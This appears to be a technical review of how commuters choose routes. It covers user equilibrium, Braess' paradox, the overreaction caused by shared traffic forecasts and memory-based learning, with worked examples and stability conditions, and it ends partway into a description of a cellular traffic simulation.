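# Commuter route choice with shared traffic forecasts and personal memory: when drivers reach user equilibrium

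## User equilibrium, traffic information and what it means to converge

A commuter with more than one route to work picks one each morning, finds out how long it takes, and picks again the next day. She relies mainly on a navigation app and her own memory of past travel times. The app shows her and thousands of other drivers the same predicted time for every route. Her memory is private and covers only the routes she has tried. The two can easily disagree. For example, the app may show the motorway as four minutes faster on a morning when she remembers three bad weeks on it.

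When a whole population makes such choices every day, the standard prediction is that it will reach a user equilibrium, a distribution of drivers over the routes in which no driver could save time by switching. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) explain in *Wardrop Equilibria* that planners use equilibrium models to predict how commuters would respond to a new road or a toll change that a government is considering. If drivers never settle near the equilibrium, those predictions lose much of their basis. Whether they settle may depend on whether they follow the traffic forecast or their own memory when they choose a route. In *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) consider a mixture of the two groups more realistic than a population in which everyone follows the forecast or everyone follows memory.

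### User equilibrium and system optimum

The formal idea dates from 1952, when Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, asked how traffic would spread over alternative roads after one of them was improved. Planners at the time usually assumed some speed for the new road and assigned every vehicle to the quickest route. Wardrop objected that speed depends on flow, so rerouting vehicles changes the speeds on which the rerouting was based. He proposed two criteria. The first is that all routes in use take the same time, and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. The second is that the average journey time is as small as possible.

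A distribution that meets the equal-times criterion is a user equilibrium, also known as a user optimum or Wardrop equilibrium. In symbols, let $h_r$ be the flow on route $r$ and $c_r(h)$ the time that route takes when the flows are $h$. Then $h$ is a user equilibrium if

$$c_r(h) = \min_q c_q(h) \quad \text{for every route } r \text{ with } h_r > 0,$$

where $q$ runs over all routes between the same two places. The basic model treats traffic as a fluid, so that one driver's choice has only an infinitesimal effect on everyone else.

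With a countable number of cars, a user optimum can be pure or mixed. In a pure user optimum, each driver keeps to one route, and the travel times on the used routes are equal. In a mixed user optimum, each driver picks among routes with fixed probabilities, and the expected travel times are equal. These correspond to pure and mixed Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

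An equilibrium exists under mild conditions. It is enough that the time on each road varies continuously with its traffic and never falls as traffic grows. The economist Martin Beckmann and two co-authors found the standard proof in the 1950s. For each road $a$, take the area under the curve of travel time $t_a$ from zero up to the present flow $f_a$, and add these areas over all roads:

$$\sum_a \int_0^{f_a} t_a(z)\,dz.$$

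The flows that make this sum smallest are a user equilibrium, but the proof does not establish that drivers will ever find it. Wardrop thought it fair to assume that traffic would "settle down into an equilibrium situation", but did not explain how. Correa and Stier-Moses describe the equilibrium as the steady state that follows a period of successive adjustments. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives a weaker interpretation. Because route choices and congestion determine each other, a planner looks for a prediction in which the two agree. Such a prediction can be consistent even if drivers starting from a different pattern of flows would circle around it forever. Whether they would reach it depends on stability conditions, which require a separate theory.

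The system optimum is the distribution of traffic that is best for the network as a whole, which depends on the measure used. Wardrop minimised the average travel time, which for a fixed number of drivers is the same as minimising the total. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess, working in 1968 without knowledge of Wardrop's paper, minimised the longest time on any used route. In the English translation of his article, *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), he leaves the choice of measure to planners but asks whether a person can be required to accept a long drive to lower the mean. Nagurney and Boyce (2005), in their *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"*, trace the terms "user optimal" and "system optimal" to a 1969 paper by Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow.

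### Six cars and a new road

Braess' example shows how much the two optima can differ. Six cars travel from the same origin to the same destination. At first, four roads form two routes. Route 14 follows road 1 and then road 4, and route 23 follows road 2 and then road 3. Driving along road 1 or road 3 takes $10n$ time units when $n$ cars use that road, and driving along road 2 or road 4 takes $50+n$. So roads 1 and 3 are short but clog quickly, while roads 2 and 4 are long but slow down little as traffic grows.

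In this four-link network, the pure user optimum puts three cars on each route, and every driver's trip takes $30 + 53 = 83$. A driver who switched routes would be the fourth car on the other route and take $40 + 54 = 94$, so nobody switches. This distribution is also the system optimum.

Now add road 5, which takes $10+n$ and links the end of road 1 to the start of road 3. It opens route 153, made up of both short roads and the connection between them. While nobody uses it, the new route appears to take $30 + 10 + 30 = 70$. A real car adds to the traffic it joins, so the first driver to leave route 14 for the new route takes $30 + 11 + 40 = 81$. That still saves her 2 units. But she is now on road 3 as well, and the three drivers on route 23 find their time up from 83 to 93. One of them can cut his time to 92 by moving to the new route himself, and does. After these two switches each of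 the three routes carries two cars, and each takes 92:

- Route 14: $40 + 52 = 92$
- Route 23: $52 + 40 = 92$
- Route 153: $40 + 12 + 40 = 92$

No single driver can improve on this, because going back from the new route to an old one would take 93. Each of the two switches saved time for the driver who made it, but together they left all six drivers 9 units worse off than before the road opened. This is Braess' paradox, in which a new road can lengthen everyone's trip when drivers choose their own routes. In the five-link network, the system optimum leaves road 5 empty and keeps everyone at 83, but it can't last because any driver can see a faster route.

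Beckmann's sum helps explain this result because selfish switching reduces it, even when total travel time increases. Between the old distribution and the new one, the sum falls from 399 to 386, while the six drivers' total travel time rises from 498 to 552.

Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, report that the paradox occurs in this network only when demand is between 2.58 and 8.89 cars, treating cars as divisible. Without the new road, the two old routes each take $50 + 5.5d$, where $d$ is demand. When traffic is light, everyone uses the new route, which takes $10 + 21d$. This is faster than the old routes were without the new road as long as $d$ is below 2.58. When traffic is heavy, the new route would take at least $10 + 10d$, even for the first driver to try it. Above 8.89, this is longer than the time on the old routes, so nobody uses the new road.

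Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, work out the mixed user optima for the same six cars, where drivers choose their routes at random. In the four-link network every driver picks each route with probability 1/2, and the expected time is 88.5 instead of 83, even though each route still carries three cars on average. The expected time is higher because a driver on route 14 is certain to be there herself, while each of the other five is there with probability 1/2, so she should expect $1 + 5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 3.5$ cars on her route. A route with $n$ cars takes $50 + 11n$, so the extra half car adds 5.5 to her expected time.

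In the five-link network, the mixed equilibrium has probabilities of 5/13 for each old route and 3/13 for the new one, with an expected time of about 93.7. The paradox persists, but the rise in travel time is 5.2 units instead of 9. Equal probabilities, the natural counterpart of two cars per route, would give an expected time of 96 on an old route and 99.3 on the new one, because the new route uses both of the roads that clog quickly and is exposed to random crowding on each. Drivers must therefore take the new route with a lower probability for the expected times to be equal. In the fluid model, where a single car has no effect on travel times, the difference between the pure and mixed equilibria disappears. It may remain in simulations of individual cars on the Braess network, so a comparison of simulated drivers with equilibrium has to specify which equilibrium it uses.

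### What a driver can know

All this assumes that drivers know the travel times. In practice their information varies, and Bittihn and Schadschneider classify it in two ways. Information is public if every driver could in principle get it, and personal if only one driver has it. It is also historical, current or predictive, depending on whether it describes past trips, the present state of the roads, or future trips.

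A commuter's personal historical information is her memory of past trips. It covers only the routes she has used, on the days she used them, and it changes slowly. If she averages her last thirty trips on a road, one trip that takes thirty minutes longer than usual raises her estimate by one minute. Public historical information consists of the published durations of trips that other people have completed.

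Traffic information is current less often than it seems. A road sign can show current traffic densities or speeds, but not current travel times, because nobody knows how long a trip takes until it is over. Suppose a driver finishes a 40-minute trip at 8:40 and her time appears online immediately. That time reflects the traffic she met after leaving at 8:00, and someone setting out at 8:40 may meet quite different traffic.

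Public predictive information is the shared forecast. Navigation apps combine their users' positions with large amounts of past data to show an expected travel time for each route. Google doesn't publish the details of its method. Most apps also recommend a route, which makes their information prescriptive as well as descriptive. In principle, an app could use its recommendations to spread drivers out and move the network towards the system optimum. Bittihn and Schadschneider knew of no such system in use when they wrote.

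### When a forecast changes the traffic it predicts

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather. A traffic forecast does affect traffic, because the people who read it are the traffic.

Braess' roads illustrate the difficulty. Suppose an app computes each route's time from the latest known distribution of cars. On the first morning three cars use each of the old routes and none use the new one, so the app shows 83 for each old route and 70 for the new one. If one driver switches to the new route, she takes 81, which is longer than the app forecast but still shorter than her old route. If all six switch, they all use route 153 and take $60 + 16 + 60 = 136$. The app now shows 136 for the new route and 110 for each old route, since each old route includes either road 1 or road 3, which are still full of cars. The next morning everybody goes back to the old routes, three to each, and takes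 83. The app again shows 70 for the new route, and the cycle repeats. The forecast for the route people choose is wrong every day, alternately 66 too low and 27 too high, even though the app's arithmetic is correct for the traffic it started from.

This is overreaction, in which so many drivers respond to the same information that their response makes it wrong. The number of followers clearly matters, since one follower did herself no harm and six did a great deal of harm. Relying on memory seems less likely to cause overreaction, because two drivers with different memories may react differently on the same morning. But this is only a plausible guess so far, since drivers who all sat in the same jam yesterday also share a memory of it.

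A forecaster could try to allow for drivers' response in advance. In *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance*, his MIT doctoral thesis, Bottom (2000) calls guidance consistent when the forecast behind it is still right after drivers have reacted to it. He treats finding such a forecast as a fixed-point problem. Drivers choose routes after seeing a forecast, their choices produce traffic, and that traffic implies a new forecast. The original forecast is consistent if the new one matches it.

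In the four-link network, the consistent forecast is 83 for both routes. This forecast is right only if three drivers take each route, but two equal predictions give drivers no reason to prefer either one. Something outside the forecast, such as chance or habit, has to divide them. A switching threshold is a natural way to include habit, since drivers stay on their usual route when the expected saving is below the threshold.

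### Three meanings of convergence

Researchers who report that drivers "reach" or converge to a user equilibrium may mean that the average times on the used routes become equal over many days, that the route shares (the fractions of drivers on each route) stop fluctuating by more than chance would produce, or that individual drivers stop switching routes. All three hold in a pure user optimum that lasts.

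Traffic can easily meet one standard of convergence and fail others. If the six drivers in the four-link network all take route 14 on odd days and route 23 on even days, the crowded route takes $60 + 56 = 116$ each day and the empty one would take 50. Over two days each route averages 83, which is exactly the equilibrium time, so the drivers have converged by the standard of equal average times. But they all switch routes every day, the share on route 14 alternates between 100% and 0%, and every trip takes 116.

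The average conceals the swings because a route's time here rises in a straight line with the number of cars. Its average over days then depends only on the average number of cars, however wildly the daily number varies. Drivers fare worse than the route average because most of them are on the road when it is crowded, and nobody is there to enjoy the empty days. The same effect accounts for the 88.5 of the mixed user optimum. Five patterns of behaviour on these two routes give the following results:

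| Behaviour of the six drivers | Average time on the two routes | Average time per driver | Are route shares steady? | Have drivers stopped switching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three keep to each route | 83 and 83 | 83 | Yes | Yes |
| Every day one driver from each route trades places | 83 and 83 | 83 | Yes | No |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 83 and 83 | 88.5 | Yes, apart from chance | No |
| All six alternate together | 83 and 83 | 116 | No | No |
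| Two keep to one route and four to the other | 72 and 94 | 86.7 | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that drivers can stop switching while travel times are still unequal. Any one of the four drivers on the slow route could save 11 units by moving, but if their switching thresholds are all higher than that, they stay and the network settles outside the user equilibrium.

Chance causes larger fluctuations in route shares when there are fewer drivers. If $N$ drivers each toss a coin to choose between two routes, the share on one route typically differs from one half by about $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. For six drivers that is 20 percentage points, and an exact three-three split occurs on only 31 per cent of days. For 600 drivers it is 2 points, so a swing of 20 points would need another explanation, and overreaction would be an obvious candidate.

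Equality of travel times also needs a tolerance. In a traffic model with random movements, travel times vary even if nobody changes route, so Bittihn and Schadschneider define both the pure and the mixed optimum by mean travel times. When they searched for these optima in their simulated five-link networks, they accepted a distribution if the differences between the three route times added up to less than 100 time steps, on trips that took roughly 600 to 2,200 steps.

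Car counts are enough to check average travel times and route shares, but not whether individual drivers have stopped switching routes, because two drivers who trade routes leave every count unchanged. Bittihn and Schadschneider write that in their simulations, route shares show how close the network is to a pure or a mixed optimum, but finding out which of the two the drivers have reached requires following each driver from trip to trip.

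## What mathematical theory predicts about forecasts and memory

Beckmann's proof establishes that an equilibrium exists but leaves open how drivers could find it. In 1973 the American economist Robert Rosenthal gave a version for whole cars that does suggest how. He studied congestion games, in which each player chooses a set of shared resources, such as the roads of a route, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. For each road $a$, add up the times it would take with one car, with two cars, and so on up to its present number of cars $n_a$. Then add the results over all roads:

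$$\Phi = \sum_a \sum_{i=1}^{n_a} t_a(i).$$

This sum is the potential function. When a driver changes route, the sum loses the last term for each road he leaves and gains a term for each road he joins. The lost terms are his travel times on the old roads and the gained terms are his travel times on the new ones, so the potential changes by exactly as much as his own travel time.

In Braess' six-car example, the two switches to the new road lower the potential from 432 to 430 and then to 429. After that, no single driver can lower it further by switching routes.

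This is why drivers who improve one at a time always reach an equilibrium. Each improving switch lowers the potential, so the drivers can never return to an earlier distribution, and six cars can be distributed over three routes in only a finite number of ways. The switching stops at a pure user optimum, where no driver can save time by switching alone. If all six cars start on the new route, the potential is 501, which is 72 above its minimum. Every travel time in the example is a whole number, so each improving switch lowers the potential by at least 1, and the drivers need at most 72 switches.

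For this to work, drivers don't have to pick the best available route or take turns in any particular order, and occasional mistakes do little harm. *Dynamic system optimal traffic assignment with atomic users* (2021) draws on a theorem by Marden and Shamma about players who revise their choices one at a time and usually, but not always, choose the better option. As mistakes become rare, they spend almost all their time in the states with the best value of the potential.

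The argument fails when several drivers switch at once, because each driver's saving depends on the others staying put. If all six move to the new route together, the potential rises from 432 to 501, although any one of them moving alone would have lowered it. Far fewer drivers can cause overshooting. Suppose the cars on the four-link network split four and two. If one driver leaves the crowded route, the times become equal. If two leave, the split reverses to two and four, and if three leave, it becomes one and five, which is worse than the original imbalance. Commuters don't switch one at a time, so whether they converge depends on how many of them respond to the same difference in travel time, and how strongly.

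### A two-route model of memory

A small illustrative model makes this dependence precise. The model is not a published result, but its first stability condition agrees with a theorem discussed below.

Let $N$ drivers choose every day between two identical routes, each of which takes $a + bn$ when $n$ cars use it. Treat the drivers as a fluid, and let $x_t$ be the fraction on route 1 on day $t$. Route 1 then takes longer than route 2 by

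$$D_t = bN(2x_t - 1),$$

which is negative when route 1 is faster. Drivers remember a difference $M_t$ from past trips and choose by a logit rule, a standard formula for choices that are sensible but imperfect:

$$x_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta M_t}}.$$

The sensitivity $\theta$ measures how reliably they pick the route that seems faster. At $\theta = 0$ they toss a coin, and at very large $\theta$ they nearly all take the route with the shorter remembered time. After each trip they update their memory, giving weight $w$ to the latest day:

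$$M_{t+1} = (1-w)M_t + wD_t.$$

With $w = 1$ they remember only yesterday. With $w = 0.1$, a trip loses half its influence in about a week.

The equal split is an equilibrium. To see whether drivers return to it after a small disturbance, note that for small $M_t$ the logit curve is nearly a straight line, with $x_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2} - \theta M_t/4$. Putting this into the formula for $D_t$ gives

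$$D_t \approx -kM_t, \qquad k = \frac{bN\theta}{2}.$$

The number $k$ is the strength of the feedback. If drivers remember route 1 as one minute slower, enough of them avoid it to make it $k$ minutes faster. The memory therefore changes from day to day by a constant factor:

$$M_{t+1} \approx [1 - w(1+k)]\,M_t.$$

The disturbance dies out if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which means

$$w(1+k) < 2.$$

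In Braess' four-link network, for example, $a = 50$, $b = 11$ and $N = 6$, so $k = 33\theta$. Reaching $k = 5$ requires a sensitivity $\theta$ of about 0.15, at which 82 per cent of drivers choose a route that seems 10 units faster. That is not an extreme response, since 10 units is about 12 per cent of the 83-unit equilibrium trip. If these drivers remember only yesterday, a 10-unit difference grows to 42 units the next day and almost 66 the day after. From then on, nearly everybody changes route every day. If they instead give the latest day a weight of 0.1, the remembered difference shrinks from 10 units to 4.8, then to 2.0 and 0.8.

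Giving the latest day too little weight slows convergence. At $w = 0.01$ and $k = 5$, the factor is 0.94, so drivers need about 11 days to halve an error. Convergence is fastest at $w = 1/(1+k)$, or one sixth when $k = 5$.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) analysed a more general form of the same kind of learning in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*. For two equal routes, their stability condition reduces to $w(1+k) < 2$. They also proved that whenever the equilibrium is locally stable, drivers reach it from every starting point where both routes carry some traffic.

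A long memory retains old days and reduces the influence of the latest one. Bielawski and colleagues help separate these effects by holding the latest day's influence fixed and varying only how fast drivers forget. With equal routes, the largest stable influence of the latest day is exactly twice as high when drivers forget nothing as when they forget everything. In the averaging model above, memory stabilises traffic mostly by making drivers slower to react. Lowering $w$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the largest stable $k$ from 1 to 19. Reducing the latest day's influence accounts for a factor of 10, and retaining older days for a factor of only 1.9.

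This also limits what we can learn from the model about personal memory. All its drivers share one memory of both routes, including the one they didn't take. Yu, Han and Ochieng (2018) point out in *Day-to-Day Dynamic Traffic Assignment with Imperfect Information, Bounded Rationality and Information Sharing* that traditional models tend to assume complete information about all the alternatives. This model isolates the effect of reacting slowly. It leaves out differences between drivers' memories, which might stabilise traffic further, and gaps in each driver's knowledge, which might keep some drivers on a slow route.

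### When some drivers follow yesterday's times

Now let a share $q$ of the drivers ignore their memory and respond only to the published times of the previous day, with the same sensitivity as everyone else. The rest still use their memory. Close to equilibrium,

$$D_t \approx -k\,[\,qD_{t-1} + (1-q)M_t\,],$$

and the memory follows the same rule as before. To find out whether disturbances grow, look for one that is multiplied by some number $\lambda$ each day. Substituting it into the two equations gives

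$$\lambda^2 - [1 - w - kq - wk(1-q)]\,\lambda - kq(1-w) = 0.$$

For $w$ below 1, the product of the two solutions is negative, so one is positive and the other negative. The positive one is always below 1, because the left-hand side equals $w(1+k)$ at $\lambda = 1$, which is greater than zero. Instability can come only from the negative solution passing $-1$, which produces an alternation from one day to the next. Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives the limit on the informed share:

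$$q < \frac{2 - w - wk}{2k(1-w)}.$$

For $k = 5$ and $w = 0.1$ this is $1.4/9$, or about 0.16. A population that is comfortably stable when everybody relies on memory becomes unstable once roughly one driver in six follows yesterday's times. Other values give the following limits:

| Strength of feedback $k$ | Almost fixed memory ($w$ near 0) | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 47% | 39% |
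| 5 | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | Unstable even without followers |

The limit is highest in the column for an almost fixed memory, but even there it is only $1/k$. Drivers with a very long memory hardly react to daily swings, so the followers act as a smaller population with feedback $kq$, which must be below 1 for stability. If the other drivers update their memories faster, they start to react to the same swings and the limit falls. When $k$ is below 1, every driver could follow yesterday's times without causing instability.

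Past the limit, the swings stay bounded because at most all of the followers can take the same route. On Braess' four-link network with $k = 5$, $w = 0.1$ and half the drivers following yesterday's times, the two routes alternate between about 64 and 102 units. Simulations of mixed populations can test whether a similar limit appears when drivers have separate memories and cars obstruct each other.

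### Forecasts that allow for the response

Suppose that the followers now get a forecast that allows for their response, instead of yesterday's times. The forecaster announces a difference $F$ for today, and they respond to it by the logit rule. The actual difference will be

$$D(F) = -bN\left[q\tanh\frac{\theta F}{2} + (1-q)\tanh\frac{\theta M_t}{2}\right],$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve running from $-1$ to $1$. This is the logit rule written out for both groups. The forecast is self-consistent if $D(F) = F$, which makes it a fixed point of the kind Bottom described.

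Exactly one such forecast exists every day. As $F$ rises, more followers avoid route 1, so $D(F)$ never rises. $D(F)$ is also continuous and stays between $-bN$ and $bN$, so a line that rises steadily without limit crosses it exactly once. When the two forecast times are equal, followers choose each route with equal probability under the logit rule.

Close to equilibrium, the self-consistent forecast is

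$$F = -\frac{k(1-q)}{1+kq}\,M_t,$$

and the condition for stability becomes

$$\frac{w(1+k)}{1+kq} < 2.$$

Traffic becomes more stable as more drivers follow a self-consistent forecast, whereas it becomes less stable as more drivers follow a forecast based on yesterday's times. With $k = 5$ and half the drivers informed, a remembered difference of one minute produces an actual difference of 0.7 minutes, compared with 5 minutes if everybody relied on memory. The difference is smaller because the informed drivers know which route the others are about to take, and enough of them take the other route.

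To achieve this, the forecaster has to know how travel times rise with traffic, how many people will drive, what share of them will see the forecast, how sensitive they are to it, and what the other drivers remember that morning. A mistake about any of these can make the forecast wrong. Suppose half the drivers follow the forecast but the forecaster believes that only a quarter do. If $k = 5$ and drivers remember route 1 as one minute slower than route 2, she forecasts that route 1 will be 1.7 minutes faster. Because more drivers follow the forecast than she expected, route 1 is instead 1.7 minutes slower.

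The obvious way to calculate the forecast is to guess one, work out the traffic it would cause, use the result as the next guess and repeat. This converges only if $kq$ is below 1, for the same reason that drivers who follow yesterday's times produce stable traffic only when their feedback is weak. The forecaster can avoid this problem by moving each guess only part of the way towards the new result, and any overshooting then happens in the calculation, before drivers see the forecast.

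Cantarella and Watling (2016), in *Modelling road traffic assignment as a day-to-day dynamic, deterministic process*, analyze such forecasts in a general setting. Today's traffic depends on yesterday's in most day-to-day models, but with an ideal information system that forecasts perfectly, it also depends on itself. Under suitable mathematical conditions, one can solve for today's traffic and recover an ordinary day-to-day model, as the formula for $F$ does here. They regard such a system as a benchmark that cannot exist in the real world.

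A forecaster might settle for the easier goal of a signal that is not fully accurate but does not destabilise traffic. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) notes that raw delay information can amplify fluctuations or destabilise a network. It identifies a flexible class of signals, based on traffic density, that guarantee a stable equilibrium. The guarantee covers free-flowing traffic but does not yet extend to the congested conditions in which commuters most want a forecast.

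### What the classic models prove

Horowitz (1984), in *The stability of stochastic equilibrium in a two-link transportation network*, was the first to describe day-to-day route choice explicitly. He studied three models of how drivers on two routes learn from experience. Even when there was only one equilibrium, traffic could converge to it, oscillate around it indefinitely, or settle somewhere quite different. In the last case, where traffic settled typically depended on the initial traffic or drivers' initial beliefs. He also warned that convergence could be too slow to justify the usual assumption that traffic is close to equilibrium.

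The equilibrium in his models is a stochastic user equilibrium, in which no driver believes he could save time by switching, although some are mistaken. It is the same as the user equilibrium when the two routes are identical, but when they are unequal their travel times generally differ, because some drivers keep choosing the slower route by mistake.

*Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (Li, Wang and Nie, 2023) sets out the conditions Horowitz needed to prove convergence when drivers average the latest time with their previous estimate. The weight on the latest day must eventually become small enough, but the sum of the weights over time must be infinite. If the weights shrink too fast, drivers stop learning before they have corrected their early impressions. The proof also requires drivers to make some errors of perception. As these errors vanish, $\theta$ and therefore $k$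 grow without limit, and the condition $w(1+k) < 2$ forces $w$, the weight on the latest day, towards zero. Drivers who average their experience therefore find it harder to reach a stochastic equilibrium that is closer to a true user equilibrium.

*The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment* (Smith, 1984) gave a more optimistic result the same year. In its model, drivers move continuously from slower routes to faster ones, at a rate proportional to the traffic on the slower route and to the difference in travel time. Smith proved that traffic always approaches the set of user equilibria if there are no explicit capacity limits and travel times are monotone, which roughly means that routes become slower, on balance, as they gain traffic. The proof uses Lyapunov's method, which involves finding a quantity that keeps falling until traffic reaches equilibrium.

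Smith's result differs from Horowitz's largely because the two models treat time differently. In Smith's model drivers respond at once to every small change, so they never overshoot. The equivalent in the two-route model is to make each adjustment so small that $w(1+k)$ stays below 2 however large $k$ is. Smith and Watling (2016), in *A route-swapping dynamical system and Lyapunov function for stochastic user equilibrium*, later developed a similar Lyapunov function for drivers who make logit errors. Both results describe drivers who adjust continuously to up-to-date travel times. Commuters usually commit to a route for the day and learn the outcome afterwards, so the discrete models seem to fit them better.

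Watling (1999) pointed out in *Stability of the stochastic equilibrium assignment problem* that Horowitz's analysis applied only to two-link networks. Cantarella and Cascetta (1995) had already given stability conditions for general networks in *Dynamic Processes and Equilibrium in Transportation Networks*. They also allowed for habit by assuming that only some drivers reconsider their route on a given day. Li and colleagues explain that such a system is stable if either the share of drivers who reconsider or the weight given to the latest day is small enough.

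In the two-route model, habit makes the equilibrium more stable. If everyone looks only at yesterday's times, and a randomly chosen fraction $\alpha$ of drivers reconsider each day while the others repeat their last choice, the stability condition is $\alpha(1+k) < 2$. This has the same form as the condition for memory. With $k = 5$, the equilibrium is stable if fewer than a third of drivers reconsider each day. If the published times are two days old, the condition becomes $\alpha k < 1$, which lowers the limit to a fifth. Just above that limit, each cycle of swings lasts about five and a half days instead of two, so an observer might not recognise the swings as a reaction to information. A switching threshold differs from this kind of habit because it also creates a band of resting points around the equilibrium.

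### Traffic that never settles on one value

Cascetta (1989), in *A stochastic process approach to the analysis of temporal dynamics*, argued that no transport system stays in the same state, because demand, choices and travel times vary from day to day. His model describes each day's traffic as a random draw that depends on earlier days. Under fairly general conditions, the probabilities of the possible traffic patterns approach a fixed distribution, whatever the starting point. By the standards of convergence set out earlier, route shares become steady apart from chance variation, while individual drivers keep switching routes. Earlier researchers had used day-to-day dynamics mainly to justify equilibrium. Cantarella and Watling credit Cascetta with treating the process itself as the model instead.

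The random and deterministic approaches are closely related. In *Modelling sources of variation in transportation systems*, Watling and Cantarella (2013) review Davis and Nihan's result that, as demand and road capacity grow together, the distribution of daily traffic approaches a normal distribution whose mean is the stochastic user equilibrium. Networks with several such equilibria can behave in more complicated ways. Watling and Cantarella also note that one long simulation is enough to estimate averages and variances if the process has a single stationary distribution and converges to it, but that otherwise the starting conditions may matter.

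Chance and overreaction can reinforce each other. In the two-route model, let each driver draw a route independently with the logit probability. Near a stable equilibrium, the variance of the route share is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4N}\left[1 + \frac{wk^2}{(1+k)\,(2 - w(1+k))}\right].$$

The factor $1/4N$ is the variance in a route's share of drivers when each driver chooses by tossing a fair coin. For 600 drivers with $k = 5$ and $w = 0.1$, typical swings are 2.3 percentage points, slightly above the 2 points from coin tosses. With $w = 0.3$ the equilibrium is still stable but typical swings reach 5.5 points, so unusually large swings don't prove that the equilibrium has become unstable.

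### Adding up experience instead of averaging it

Li and colleagues found a way for drivers who make imperfect choices to reach an exact user equilibrium. Their drivers add up each route's travel times over all past days instead of averaging them, and choose by a logit rule based on the totals. If one route has taken 100 minutes longer than another in total over 100 days, the average difference is one minute, but the driver responds to the full 100. Adding up is therefore equivalent to averaging while becoming steadily more sensitive to the average. This growing sensitivity removes the errors that separate a stochastic user equilibrium from an exact one, and each new day's influence on the average shrinks fast enough to offset the driver's growing sensitivity.

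One of their examples has three parallel routes for three units of traffic. The travel times with $x$ units on a route are $x$, $x + 1$ and $x + 2.25$ respectively. In the user equilibrium, two thirds of drivers take the first route, one third take the second and nobody takes the third. In their simulation, drivers starting without any preference reach this split in 12 days. If drivers of the same sensitivity averaged their experience instead, the resting point would be roughly 41, 33 and 26 per cent, with about a quarter of drivers still on the third route even though it is never the fastest.

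The approach also explains why equally fast routes can attract different numbers of drivers. At equilibrium the first two routes take the same time, but a driver who compares totals still favours the first because it was faster while traffic was adjusting. Comparing recent averages would give the driver no reason to prefer either route.

Li and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point if travel times change smoothly with traffic and satisfy a condition related to monotonicity. The weight on new days must also either be constant and small enough or shrink towards zero, but not too fast. In the two-route model with a constant weight $\eta$ on each new day, local convergence requires $\eta k < 2$, so overshooting remains possible. The behavioural assumption is harder to accept, because it implies that someone who has commuted for ten years responds to a given average difference far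 more strongly than someone who started last month. If a road improves permanently, a driver with years of accumulated dislike for it may also take a long time to return.

### When overshooting becomes chaotic

In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when drivers who add up their experience react too strongly. Their drivers use multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm that lowers the probability of choosing a route according to its latest travel time. With two routes whose travel times are proportional to their traffic, there is always a critical number of drivers above which the equilibrium is unstable. For example, if the routes are equal, each driver adds half a time unit to the route he uses, and the learning rate is 1 per cent, the threshold is about 800 drivers.

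Above the threshold, the outcome depends on the equilibrium split. If the split is exactly half and half, traffic falls into a two-day cycle, and in large populations nearly all drivers switch routes every day. Their trips then take almost twice as long as they would at equilibrium. With any other split, sufficiently high demand leads to chaos. Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points for which any two histories repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. Although the rule is deterministic, a small error in measuring today's traffic can make a forecast for next month badly wrong.

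The average route shares over time still converge exactly to their equilibrium values. This happens because the drivers' accumulated preference for a route changes each day in proportion to the gap between the route's actual share and its equilibrium share. Since the preference stays within bounds, the gaps must average out to zero.

Bielawski and colleagues extended the analysis to drivers who gradually forget. Forgetting allows weaker reactions to destabilise the equilibrium, but it also makes the resulting swings simpler and can make them easier to predict. When the equilibrium split is 40 to 60 and drivers forget nothing, stronger reactions eventually lead to chaos. If they discount the past by 25 per cent a day, chaos begins only at much stronger reactions. At 50 per cent a day, the traffic pattern is never more complex than a two-day cycle.

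*Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) proves that chaos occurs with just two players in every congestion game with two strategies, if they learn fast enough. Chaos therefore does not depend on treating drivers as a continuous flow. The results for large populations assume that road space stays fixed as drivers are added. In the two-route model, the feedback depends on $bN$, the extra time if everyone used the same route. Severe congestion and strong reactions threaten the equilibrium, but a large population alone does not. A city with twice as many drivers and twice the road capacity has the same $bN$ and is no closer to instability.

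All these models fix the departure time. Stability may be harder to achieve when commuters also choose when to leave. *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (2026) considers travellers who differ in how much they mind arriving early or late. It proves that a unique equilibrium exists but is unstable under a wide family of plausible day-to-day adjustments in which travellers respond selfishly to local differences in cost. Travellers fail to converge to this equilibrium even when they start arbitrarily close to it.

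## How the simulated drivers in the Braess network choose

Bittihn and Schadschneider simulate individual cars, which take up space and can hold up the cars behind them, whereas the models discussed so far calculate travel times from a formula. Most of those models also give all drivers the same memory, but in this simulation each driver chooses her own route, using either her own record of past trips or a forecast based on where all the cars are now. *Stochastic Transport Models on Simple Networks*, Bittihn's 2018 doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne, gives the fullest description of the model.

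### Roads made of cells

Every road in the simulation is a totally asymmetric exclusion process (TASEP), a row of cells that are each empty or hold one car. The computer repeatedly picks a cell at random. If the cell holds a car and the next cell is empty, the car moves forward one cell. One time step, or sweep, consists of as many picks as there are cells in the network. A car therefore gets one turn per sweep on average, but it may get none or several in any given sweep. A car alone on a 500-cell road needs about 500 sweeps to travel it, give or take about 22.

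Other cars slow it down. Suppose $n$ cars drive around a ring of $L$ cells, so that the density is $n/L$. In the steady state the cars are spread evenly on average, and the next cell is free with probability $1 - n/L$. That is also the average speed in cells per sweep, which gives a travel time of

$$T = \frac{L}{1 - n/L}.$$

A half-full ring takes twice as long to travel as an empty one, and a ring that is 90 per cent full takes ten times as long. In Braess' original example, each additional car adds the same travel time however full the road is.

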